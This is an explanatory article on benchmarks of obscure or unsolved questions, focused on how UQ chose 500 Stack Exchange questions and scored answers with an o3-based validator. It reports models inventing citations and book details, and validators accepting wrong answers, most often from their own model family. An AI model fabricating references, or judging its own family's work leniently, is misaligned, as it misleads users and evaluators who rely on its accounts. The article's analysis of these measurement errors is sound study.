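# Benchmarks of hard-to-find questions: how unverified answers and automated filtering distort reported accuracy

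## How a benchmark is scored when nobody is sure of the answers

A question-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to an AI model to measure what it knows or can work out. Each question normally comes with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, and the reference answers together form the answer key. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is typical. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, for which the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. A grader, now usually a language model with a prompt, compares the tested model's answer with the reference answer. The share of matches is the reported accuracy. It equals the share of questions the model truly answers correctly only if the key is right and the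 grader makes no mistakes.

### Why the questions became obscure

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and too close together to distinguish statistically. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 were private. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a cruder threshold, 80% accuracy, and found that at least one model family had passed it on nearly every benchmark released before 2025.

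Easy questions are the first to stop being useful, and builders must keep replacing them, a cycle that *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls a "benchmark treadmill". The same paper points out that many people can write and check easy or medium questions, but far fewer can do so at the edge of expert knowledge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds that the time and cost of building and verifying tasks make it hard for updates to keep pace with the leading models.

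Benchmark builders turned to hard-to-find questions, whose answers are obscure, scattered over several sources or not known to have been written down. Some commissioned questions from specialists, as with the 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam. Others took facts from little-read web pages or collected questions that nobody had answered. Even these benchmarks did not stay difficult for long. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *UQ* that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, had replaced the exam with a refined 1,000-question version, on which the best model scored 68%. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original among its legacy tests.

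When a question's answer is hard to find, few people can check it, so the builder of a benchmark with thousands of such questions needs a way to decide what counts as correct that takes less work than verifying each answer.

### With a reference answer and without one

The more familiar design keeps a reference answer for every question, although nobody has firmly established that the answer is right. The question's author supplies the answer, perhaps with a link or a written solution. A second annotator, who checks new questions, may then answer the question independently or read through the solution. After that, scoring works exactly as it would on an easy test. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that finds the true answer loses the point and one that repeats the author's mistake gains it, and readers can't tell from the published score that this has happened.

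The alternative is to do without reference answers. Nie and colleagues built UQ this way, using questions that had gone unanswered on the Stack Exchange forums. A validator replaces the answer key. It is an automated check, usually a prompted language model, that accepts or rejects a question or an answer without access to the true answer. The design assumes that judging an answer to a hard question is easier than producing one. Nie and colleagues chose the word "validator" because they wanted it to rule out false answers and did not expect it to prove true ones. The result is a pass rate, the share of a model's answers that the validator accepts. Turning a pass rate into an accuracy requires human verification, in which a person establishes from evidence whether an answer is right.

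### Choosing questions, confirming the key, scoring answers

An automated check can do any of these three jobs, and Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT for all three in SimpleQA. It flagged badly written questions, such as those that didn't specify units or had several possible answers. It judged whether two human trainers' answers agreed, and the team dropped questions where they did not. Then it graded the tested models' answers. Errors in each job affect the score differently.

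If the checks used to choose questions miss an ambiguous or unanswerable one, no model can reliably get it right, and scores fall. Builders also choose questions by difficulty, often with a failure screen, a rule that keeps only questions that chosen models answer wrongly. Artificial Analysis applies a milder version of this rule to CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts and scores models on the remaining 40. A failure screen cannot distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong reference answer, because in both cases the models' answers don't match the key. It keeps both, so faulty items make up a larger share of the finished benchmark than of the candidate pool.

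*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this effect for image-recognition benchmarks. In one comparison, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0% after label corrections. For the five most accurate models, between 31% and 37% of the original errors were on images that two automated judges flagged as mislabeled. But on another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the judges' corrections changed the best score by only 0.4 points, because the judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found.

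Errors in confirming the key can last for years. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) observes that builders freeze the labels at release and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. These errors usually come to light through an audit, a later check of all or some of the items in a finished benchmark. Land's audit used a statistical indicator to flag suspect items, and 81% of the flagged items proved mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. A wrong key mostly lowers scores, since good models lose points for true answers, but it can also raise them. Land found that one reward model (a model that rates other models' outputs) agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, while its peers agreed 38% of the time. That pattern would fit a model that had been trained on the faulty key.

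The two designs differ most in scoring. A grader with a reference answer only compares two short texts, and its errors are modest. When a third trainer answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions as a quality check, the grader marked 56 answers wrong, but Wei and colleagues read them and found that 15 were right. Without a reference answer, the validator has to judge for itself whether an answer is true, and it accepts many wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Voting among judges does not correct the errors they share. Repeating the check does not reliably help either. On those problems, nine rounds instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, though on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it cut that acceptance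 by a quarter.

### A pass rate of 13.5% and an accuracy of 5%

A pass rate can differ greatly from true accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 very hard questions and gets 50 right, a true accuracy of 5%. If a validator accepts 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 40 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 13.5%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
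| Correct answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts, here 80%. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 10%. Because there are 19 times as many wrong answers as correct ones, the validator accepts 95 wrong answers and 40 correct ones out of every 1,000 answers. The pass rate is therefore 13.5%, nearly three times the true accuracy of 5%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

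The validator is right in 895 of 1,000 cases, so a builder could truthfully advertise it as 89.5% accurate, even though a validator that rejected everything would be 95% accurate.

The residual error rate is the share of items still faulty among those that passed every check. If a builder used the 135 accepted answers as the reference answers for a new benchmark without further checks, 95 of them would be wrong, a residual error rate of about 70%.

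The validator is still a good filter, even though it measures accuracy poorly. A person looking for correct answers can read 135 answers instead of 1,000, and 30% of them will be right instead of 5%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference between precision and the model's own accuracy the "verifier gain", which is about 25 points in this example.

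### Precision falls as questions get harder

Recall and the false-pass rate describe how the validator treats correct and wrong answers taken separately. Precision depends as well on how many of each it receives. Write *a* for the share of answers that are correct, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-pass rate. Then

pass rate = *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)

precision = *ra* / (*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*))

As questions get harder, *a* shrinks. The accepted correct answers, *ra*, dwindle towards nothing while the accepted wrong ones grow towards *f*. Doctors meet the same arithmetic when they screen healthy people for a rare disease and most of the positive results turn out false. Here is the validator from the example, unchanged, on four sets of 1,000 answers:

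| True accuracy | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 45.0% | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 24.0% | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 10.7% | 7% |

When a model's true accuracy is 50%, the pass rate is too low, because the validator rejects 100 correct answers and accepts only 50 wrong ones. The two errors cancel when a third of the answers are correct, and below that point the pass rate is too high. A model that got every question wrong would still have a pass rate of 10%. Relative differences between models also shrink at low accuracy. A model with 5% accuracy is five times as accurate as one with 1%, but its pass rate is less than three points higher.

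Hard-to-find questions fall at the bottom of this table by design. Nie and colleagues give the scarcity of correct answers as one of two reasons their validators' precision stayed low. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that when two validators have judged the output of two different models, a gap in precision may come from the models and not from the validators.

Real validators' error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the model that answered it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems without seeing the reference answers. Recall dropped as problems got harder, often because the validator worked out its own answer, got it wrong and then rejected a correct one. The ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty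 but depended on which model had made the mistake. One validator, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which gives the validator a reason to reject their answers. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of its reasoning is consistent with it, so the validator finds nothing to object to. Lu and colleagues also found that strong models used as validators were more likely to pass wrong answers that came from themselves or from their own model family.

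These experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages have probably changed. The direction of the effect matters more. It makes progress harder to track, since a pass rate could rise from one model generation to the next simply because the newer model's mistakes are more convincing. Some evidence suggests that this is partly due to validators being too lenient. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* the link between a model's strength and its false passes disappeared once the researchers reset the acceptance threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed. That remedy requires known answers and an adjustable threshold, and Nie and colleagues note that their validators have no threshold to adjust. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* concludes that users must measure a validator again whenever the model it judges changes.

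Validation errors and key errors can thus push a score in opposite directions. Experts confirmed only a fraction of the answers that UQ's validator accepted, so its pass rates are too high. Faults in the questions and answer key of Humanity's Last Exam lowered scores, which rose by 7 to 10 points on average after Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) cleaned the set in *HLE-Verified*. Sometimes a published revision doesn't show which way the errors pushed scores. Models scored 2 points lower on average after Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience in October 2026, but the same update both corrected erroneous questions and removed ones that had become too easy.

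## Choosing 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange

A benchmark without an answer key depends heavily on its choice of questions. For UQ, Nie and colleagues wanted hard questions that somebody wanted answered. Exam writers can make a question as hard as they like, but they already know the answer, so solving it has little practical value. Nie and colleagues therefore took their questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to mythology, where users also vote posts up or down. They chose 80 sites by hand and downloaded about 3 million unanswered questions. They cut the pool to 33,916 with simple rules and then to 7,685 with language models, and people selected the final 500.

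### Views, votes and silence

The rules relied mostly on visitor behavior. A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers, accepted or not. It also needed a minimum number of views and net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes), and it had to rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. Depending on the site, the minimums ranged from 200 to 2,000 views and from 5 to 75 net upvotes. Other rules removed questions with more than 5,000 views per vote, which tended to be generic or poorly specified, and questions that contained images, had "why" in the title, or carried tags such as "homework" or "advice".

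A question is probably hard if thousands of people have seen it, dozens have upvoted it and nobody has answered it in two years. But readers can upvote a question without trying to answer it, and a view count doesn't show whether any of the viewers were qualified. A bounty (points offered for a good answer) that draws no response is better evidence, though UQ's rules didn't take bounties into account. One asker in UQ's *All Questions* wanted to know whether a four-dimensional spacecraft with a single rigid thruster could reach any rotational velocity. The asker had offered four bounties and got 29 upvotes and no response.

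### Five judgements by a language model

Next, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, answered each remaining question. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, which reasons at length before it responds, read each question and GPT-4o's answer and judged five criteria, three times each.

| Criterion | What o4-mini judged | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Is the question clear and complete? | Yes all three times |
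| Approachable | Is it logically sound and solvable in principle? | Yes all three times |
| Objective | Does it have an answer that people can verify objectively? | Yes all three times |
| Answer correctness | How likely is GPT-4o's answer to be right? | Average of 40% or less |
| Expert solvability | How likely are experts in the field to solve it? | Average of 70% or less |

The last threshold is generous. A question could pass even if o4-mini thought that experts would more likely than not solve it.

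Calling o4-mini three times can't correct a mistake it makes every time. The prompt described a benchmark of questions "unsolved by human experts", but the only evidence it gave the model was the question, its tags, the name of the site and GPT-4o's answer. Nie and colleagues left out the comments under each question, where users sometimes post hints and partial answers.

The answer-correctness criterion works like a loose failure screen, except that o4-mini decides whether GPT-4o has failed and has no reference answer to check against. UQ's validator later accepted none of GPT-4o's answers to the 500 questions. The filtering partly explains this result, because o4-mini had already removed the questions that GPT-4o seemed to answer well.

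### Why the filter's own measures had to improve

After this stage, the average estimated correctness of GPT-4o's answers fell from 51.2% to 14.1%, and average expert solvability fell from 77.8% to 32.2%. The share of questions meeting each of the three yes-or-no criteria rose to 100%. Nie and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the questions got better and, citing the drop in answer correctness, write that they "actually became harder".

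The drop in the average estimate doesn't show that the filter kept harder questions, because the filter selected on those same estimates. If you discard every question that scores above 40%, the average of the rest must be 40% or less, whatever the scores mean. Suppose o4-mini had returned random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, regardless of the question. The average would be 50% before filtering and 20% after, but the remaining questions would be no harder than the discarded ones. The real estimates surely carry more information than random numbers, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much.

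o4-mini's estimates will also tend to overstate the difficulty of the questions that pass the filter, because an easy question gets through only when the model overestimates its difficulty. A fair test would need a new measurement, such as having specialists attempt random samples of questions from before and after the filter without knowing which were which.

The 100% scores on the yes-or-no criteria have the same weakness, and some of the final questions look doubtful. One from the physics site asks whether anyone has studied a certain generalisation of quantum statistics and which non-trivial examples exist. This is closer to a request for a reading list than a question with one answer. Another, from the history site, asks for the first overland road from Sweden to Finland. The answer depends on what counts as a road, and the asker added a definition after commenters pointed this out.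 Both questions passed a filter that required o4-mini to judge them objective three times out of three.

The filter also kept 46% of the questions in life and arts, 29% of those in science and fewer than 2% of those in technology.

| Stack Exchange category | After the rules | After the language models | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 21,344 | 6,167 | 395 |
| Technology | 8,994 | 152 | 52 |
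| Life and arts | 2,922 | 1,330 | 35 |
| Culture and recreation | 394 | 27 | 16 |
| Business | 245 | 8 | 2 |

### What the human reviewers decided

The reviewers saw each question with its views, votes and other metadata, plus three attempted answers from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They judged the questions without a fixed scoring scheme and did not have to work out the answers. They removed duplicates, off-topic questions and near-trivial ones, and could treat obviously wrong or invented model answers as a sign that a question was hard.

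On the busiest sites, Nie and colleagues replaced even this review with a ranking by votes. They took the top 200 questions from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, the top 90 from the general Mathematics site, the top 40 from Theoretical Computer Science and the top 35 from Science Fiction & Fantasy. They took another 49 from five more sites in the same way, so they chose 414 of the 500 questions, or 83%, by votes alone. They argue that moderators and users already police these sites closely, so the top unanswered questions are likely to be good ones. They also concede that their budget for human review was modest and that more review might have reduced the reliance on votes.

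Votes therefore counted in the minimum and in the top-10% rule, and then determined most of the final choice. They favor questions that many readers understand and like, which are not necessarily important or difficult. The research group Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort a later collection of unsolved mathematics problems by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath*. That approach would be difficult to extend to 80 sites on unrelated subjects.

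The selected questions lean heavily towards mathematics. Of the 500, 395 are science questions, and 349 come from the MathOverflow, Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science sites. Of the 80 original sites, 45 supplied no questions. Nie and colleagues don't claim that the set represents unsolved questions in general.

They also chose a "diamond" subset of 25 questions, intended to be the best of the collection, again mainly by popularity. A question from Mathematics needed at least 2,000 views and 75 net upvotes, and one from MathOverflow needed 50 upvotes. People then reviewed the subset again to catch exceptions. The subset is even more skewed toward the same three sites, which account for 22 of the 25 questions. The other three come from Physics, Puzzling and Science Fiction & Fantasy, one from each.

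### A question about number fields

A question about rings of integers, posted in April 2016 and reproduced on UQ's site, had 185 votes. A ring of integers is part of a number field, which is the set of numbers you can get by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, starting from the fractions and one extra number. The extra number must be a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Adding √5, for example, gives every number of the form *a* + *b*√5, where *a* and *b* are fractions. The ring of integers plays the same role in a number field as the whole numbers do among the fractions.

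In the field with √5, the ring consists of all numbers *m* + *n*α, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers and α is (1 + √5)/2, so α alone generates the ring. Larger fields may also need α², α³ and so on. If such powers are enough, the ring has a power basis and mathematicians call the field monogenic. All fields made by adding one square root are monogenic, as the entry *Monogenic field* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows. *Number Fields with Arbitrarily Large Minimal Index* (2026) cites a field that is not, which Richard Dedekind found in the nineteenth century and which is built from a root of *x*³ − *x*² − 2*x* − 8. The asker wanted to know whether every field without a power basis lies inside a larger one that has one.

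The answer is known for some fields. As GPT-5 noted in its response on UQ, any abelian field (one whose symmetries can be applied in any order) lies inside a cyclotomic field, and cyclotomic fields are monogenic. For fields in general, K2-Think and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, Claude Opus 4 answered no, and GPT-5, o3-pro, o3 and o4-mini answered that the problem is open. Even an answer that only reports what is known can contain mistakes. UQ's copy of o3-pro's answer lists as a known fact that every cubic field is monogenic, which Dedekind's example refutes.

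UQ's site marks the question as unsolved. The question suits the benchmark well because it is precise and a solution would be new mathematics. It is also difficult to score, because a bare "yes" or "no" could be a lucky guess. Whoever checks an answer has to follow a proof or confirm a counterexample.

### A half-remembered story

In December 2012, a user of the Science Fiction & Fantasy site posted the question *Looking for science fiction assassination story with mysterious girl*, which received 55 votes. The user had read the story online five or six years earlier. In it, a man leaves a prison planet to assassinate a candidate for galactic president on a space station, then escapes with the help of a woman with silvery hair and multicoloured skin.

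K2-Think answered with a story by Robert Silverberg, and Claude Opus 4 tentatively suggested one by Larry Niven. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one by Michael Reaves and cited an accepted Stack Exchange answer, although UQ had selected the question because it had no answers. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did not name a story. UQ reproduces the full answer from o3-pro, which named "The Pusher" by John Varley and gave a plot summary that matched the request point by point. That answer passed the validator but failed human verification.

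This question is hard in a different way from the number-field question. If the user's memory is roughly right, the story's author could answer it at once. Everyone else has to search for the story using a few remembered details, some of which may be wrong, and the web page may no longer exist. A candidate answer is also hard to confirm, because the best judge is the person who asked in 2012.

### Unanswered does not mean unsolved

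Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may have gone unanswered for lack of attention and that models built for web browsing might quickly resolve them. They add that some may be difficult only because they once required a long search. For example, while analysing the data, the team identified a comic that one asker had read in a Norwegian magazine as a *Jeff Hawke* story from 1971, using a website that described the plot. For another question, about a 1970s book, o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. A Stack Exchange user later posted the same title, and the asker accepted it.

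The scientific questions have this problem as well. One asker on the statistics site wanted the probability distribution of a matrix obtained from random data by a standard decomposition. DeepSeek-R1 identified it as a named distribution and cited a 2003 textbook, and on first reading the asker thought the answer was correct. Apparently, the question had gone unanswered because no one who knew the book had seen it. Another asker gave the value of an integral, explained how to derive it with advanced geometry and requested a more elementary method. In a third case, about an infinite chain of number sets, the asker told the team that much of o3-pro's answer repeated points already made in the comments and in related MathOverflow threads. The rule against existing answers can't catch this kind of overlap, and o4-mini couldn't catch it without seeing the comments.

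Specialists who maintain lists of open problems also sometimes mislabel solved problems as open. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed over a thousand problems across many publications, and a website tracks which remain open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a similar effort on 700 problems from the list, which addressed 13. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) observes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and forgotten, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, though it names exceptions such as the unit distance conjecture. If a list curated by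 experts contains mislabelled problems, a collection chosen mostly by votes probably does too.

Some of UQ's questions came from researchers who were stuck. One on MathOverflow asks whether the plane can be split into two measurable sets so that each set covers half the area of every disc of radius 1. Two mathematicians had recorded it in a book of open problems in Lviv. Nie and colleagues argue that questions with many views and votes get more attention from moderators, and so are more likely to be truly unsolved. That is reasonable, but moderation is less thorough than searching the literature for each question.

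"Unsolved" labels also go out of date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a later collection of research problems, moved four items out of its open set because they were resolved in 2026. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 open-problem entries in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which only 103 remained open, although such papers favour problems on which someone made progress. Nie and colleagues suggest issuing a new version of UQ once experts confirm that about 20% of the questions are solved. The leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* credits models with ten solutions and includes no model newer than September 2025, so UQ's "unsolved" labels are little evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

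The reason a question went unanswered affects what a score on it means. A correct answer to the Norwegian comic question shows that a model can search well, while a proof about number fields would add to mathematics, yet each counts as one question out of 500. If a story has vanished from the web and nobody can confirm its title, the validator can still accept an answer, which raises the pass rate without any confirmed gain in accuracy.

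## Fifteen percent accepted, few confirmed: validators and experts on the same answers

To score answers to these 500 questions, Nie and colleagues built a validator from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a few prompts. It accepted 15% of the answers from o3-pro, the most successful model in their study. Experts and the original askers then checked about half of all the accepted answers and confirmed one in ten.

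### Nine verdicts on each answer

The validator runs three checks in a fixed order, and an answer that fails one goes no further.

The first check, cycle consistency, tests whether an answer is relevant. A model guesses the question from the answer alone, and o3 compares the guess with the real question. This catches off-topic answers but can miss false answers that are relevant, such as o3-pro's wrong title for the half-remembered assassination story.

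In the fact-and-logic check, o3 looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty reasoning. Its prompt includes the instruction "When unsure, lean toward accepting statements unless they contain clear errors."

The correctness check is much stricter. o3 works out its own full or partial solution, compares the answer with it, and should accept the answer only if it is at least 95% correct. Under its prompt, o3 must reject partial answers and those that merely state that the problem is open.

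Nie and colleagues tried two ways of repeating a check. In repeated sampling, the model judges the answer several times from scratch. In iterated reflection, it receives its earlier verdict with a request to think twice, then judges again. The validator can require either a majority of favorable verdicts or unanimity. The version used on UQ has o3 give one verdict and reconsider it twice in each of three checks, and an answer passes only if all nine verdicts are favorable.

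Validators sometimes work very well. One user asked whether a certain mapping in measure theory is continuous, and o3 answered with a proof. o3 then acted as the validator and found a false step in it. The proof assumed that functions which are zero outside a bounded region can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as you like. They can't approximate the constant function 1 on the number line, because far enough out they equal 0 and are off by 1. A human reviewer approved this objection.

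When asked about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a plausible route around the Gulf of Bothnia but dated it only to the 17th or 18th century. o3 rejected the answer as too vague, and its two reflections on that verdict added no new argument.

All these prompts are meant to work for any subject. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some fields allow much stronger checks, such as having a computer verify a proof written in the Lean language or run a program on test cases. Since most of the questions are mathematical, Lean could in principle have covered a large part of the benchmark. But someone would have had to translate each question into Lean, and the models would have had to write formal proofs.

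### Is checking easier than answering?

Nie and colleagues tested whether models are better at judging answers than at producing them. They drew 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has reference answers, and excluded multiple-choice questions. Several models answered the questions, then judged one another's answers without seeing the reference answers. o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, skill at judging also rose faster than skill at answering.

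However, the 20% and the 65% are not comparable. A question has countless possible wrong answers, but a validator only chooses between yes and no, so a coin toss would be right half the time. If about four in five answers are wrong, a validator that rejects everything is right about 80% of the time, more often than o3.

A model's skill at judging answers is also only loosely related to its skill at answering questions. With a plain prompt, o3 judged answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Gemini answered more questions correctly. When Nie and colleagues added two more models, the gap between judging and answering still tended to widen with ability, but less regularly.

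Nie and colleagues also ran the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had known answers and otherwise met UQ's criteria. Accuracy followed much the same pattern as on the exam. This is their most direct evidence that results from the exam apply to UQ. But 30 questions is a small sample, people had managed to answer all of them, and they had used this set to guide the design of the validators.

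### The test on 500 exam answers

For the main comparison, Nie and colleagues collected answers to 500 different exam questions, 100 each from o3, o4-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the answer key, 65 answers were correct and 435 were wrong, though Zhai and colleagues found some errors in the key. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Those for o3 alone cover slightly fewer than 500 answers.

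| Validator | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 59 | 386 | 13% | 91% |
| o3, plain prompt | 51 | 195 | 21% | 78% |
| o3 pipeline, three rounds per check | 22 | 49 | 31% | 34% |
| o3 pipeline, five rounds per check | 16 | 45 | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must accept | 16 | 24 | 40% | 25% |

The plain prompt asks only whether the answer is correct. With it, Claude accepted 91% of the correct answers and 89% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. Its precision was 13%, the same as picking answers at random.

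The three-round o3 pipeline is an improvement, with a recall of 34% and a false-pass rate of 11%. Also requiring a pass from Gemini halved the number of wrong answers accepted, but it excluded six correct ones. Of the answers that passed both checks, 60% were still wrong.

Nie and colleagues also report each validator's accuracy, which rose from 21.6% for Claude's plain prompt to 85.4% for the two-model pipeline. Most of that gain came from rejecting more answers. A validator that rejected all 500 would have been 87% accurate, and none of the more than 40 validators they tried did that well.

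They describe combining models as effective but expensive, and they used the three-round o3 pipeline on UQ. Because they compared all the validators on the same 500 answers, the reported precision of the one they picked is probably slightly too high.

### Why more rounds did not reliably help

Going from one round per check to three raised the o3 pipeline's precision from 24% to 31%, but going to five lowered it to 26%. The five-round pipeline accepted four fewer wrong answers than the three-round one, but also six fewer correct ones. Differences this small could be due to chance. However, precision also fell with more runs when o3 ran only the correctness check, from scratch each time, and all its verdicts had to agree. Going from three runs to five cut correct acceptances from 16 to 9 and wrong ones from 39 to 25, which lowered precision from 29% to 26%.

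Many of o3's errors recur from run to run. A single run of the correctness check accepted about 26% of the wrong answers. If each wrong answer had an independent 26% chance of being accepted in every run, fewer than one of the 435 would be expected to pass all five runs, but 25 did. A correct answer can be more likely to be rejected if o3 can't reproduce it, since one negative verdict is enough.

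Nie and colleagues write that reflection helped Claude but not o3-mini. But Claude's figures for five rounds of reflection exactly fit a sample of 81 answers, 16 of them correct, and don't fit a sample of 500. Random picking from a sample like that would have a precision of 20%, and Claude's was 23%.

Adding more models could lower precision. A majority vote of five models on the correctness check had a precision of 18%, compared with 22% for o3 alone, because the weaker models accepted most answers and could outvote o3. A debate between three models reached 25%.

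As an alternative, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes a scoring method for research-level mathematics. A model produces several candidate answers to a question, the validator scores each one, and the highest-scoring candidate is selected. The validator then only has to rank the candidates correctly. This helps find a model's best attempt, but the method selects an answer even when every candidate is wrong, so it can't measure how many questions the model has solved.

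### Favoritism and unstable rankings

Nie and colleagues next compared the accuracy each validator estimated for a model with the model's true accuracy on the exam. With simple prompts, the validators greatly overestimated accuracy. Gemini overestimated its own accuracy more than that of other models, Claude overestimated every model's accuracy, and OpenAI's models overestimated one another's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias and did not noticeably favor OpenAI's models.

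A validator can look unbiased in this comparison even if most of the answers it accepts are wrong. In the test on 500 answers, the o3 pipeline's pass rate was 14%, close to the true accuracy of 13%, but it rejected 42 correct answers and accepted 49 wrong ones. These errors nearly canceled out, though they would not on harder questions.

The choice of validator also affected which model ranked first. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models using six validators, four of the models came first at least once. Better validators did not consistently produce better rankings, although the strongest one, the o3 pipeline, reproduced the true order. The true order is unknown for unsolved questions, so nobody can tell which validator's ranking to trust. Nie and colleagues therefore warn against building leaderboards from pass rates, and UQ's site ranks models by confirmed answers.

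### Results on the unsolved questions

| Model | Accepted by the validator (of 500) | Checked by people | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, counted by question | 144 | 91 | 10 |

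The validator accepted 193 answers, including more than one for some questions. People checked 106 of these answers and confirmed 11, or about 10%. Six of the ten questions with a confirmed answer were mathematical. The other four came from the sites for physics, statistics, programming and old computers. On the diamond subset, the validator accepted four answers, and people checked three of them and found all three wrong.

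Weaker models' answers tended to fail early in the pipeline. Answers from Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often reached the fact-and-logic check and failed there.

The pipeline seems to have been stricter on UQ than on the exam, so the error rates from the exam don't carry over directly. On the exam it accepted 11% of the wrong answers, but on UQ it accepted only 5% of all answers, right or wrong, from four of the same five models. This may be because many UQ questions ask for a proof, and the correctness check is supposed to reject incomplete proofs. Nie and colleagues take the low pass rates as a sign that the questions are difficult, but some of the rejected answers may have been correct.

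The results may also still be biased toward OpenAI models. o3 was validating answers from its own model family, and o3-pro and o3 had the two highest pass rates. People confirmed 7 of the 85 OpenAI answers they checked (8%) and 4 of the 21 from other companies (19%). A validator that passed too many OpenAI answers would produce this gap, but with so few confirmed answers it could easily be chance.

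### Invented citations and other mistakes

Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. One person asked whether forcing, a technique from mathematical logic, has a standard counterpart in category theory when used to study computability. o3-pro answered yes and cited a list of publications, including a 1994 paper by van Oosten and Pitts in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*. The reviewer looked up the volume and found no such paper.

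The validator had little chance of catching this, because it relied on a reasoning model that did not search the web. Without a search, an invented paper with real authors, a real journal and a plausible title is harder to detect than a false formula, which may contradict something else in the answer. The validator was also instructed to accept doubtful statements unless they contained clear errors, which made it even easier for such a reference to pass.

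Other mistakes were visible in the answer itself. Someone asked whether a common type of algorithm for solving logical formulas is always fast on a certain class of easy ones, and o3 began its answer with "Nobody knows." The validator accepted this answer even though the correctness prompt includes an instruction to reject answers that only report a problem as open. The reviewer called o4-mini's answer about computing the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know,'" but the validator accepted that one too.

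Human reviewers did not apply one standard either. They marked both of those answers incorrect. But for the question about an infinite chain of number sets, o3-pro also said the main problem was open, and that answer counts as correct but "borderline". The asker agreed that the problem was open and found the explanation useful. A proof about an integral received the same label because it was valid but perhaps less elementary than the asker wanted.

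The reviewers were sometimes very strict. They marked o3-pro's answer incorrect because it included made-up details such as the book's length, even though it correctly named *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. A benchmark with a reference answer would have compared only the title and marked the answer correct.

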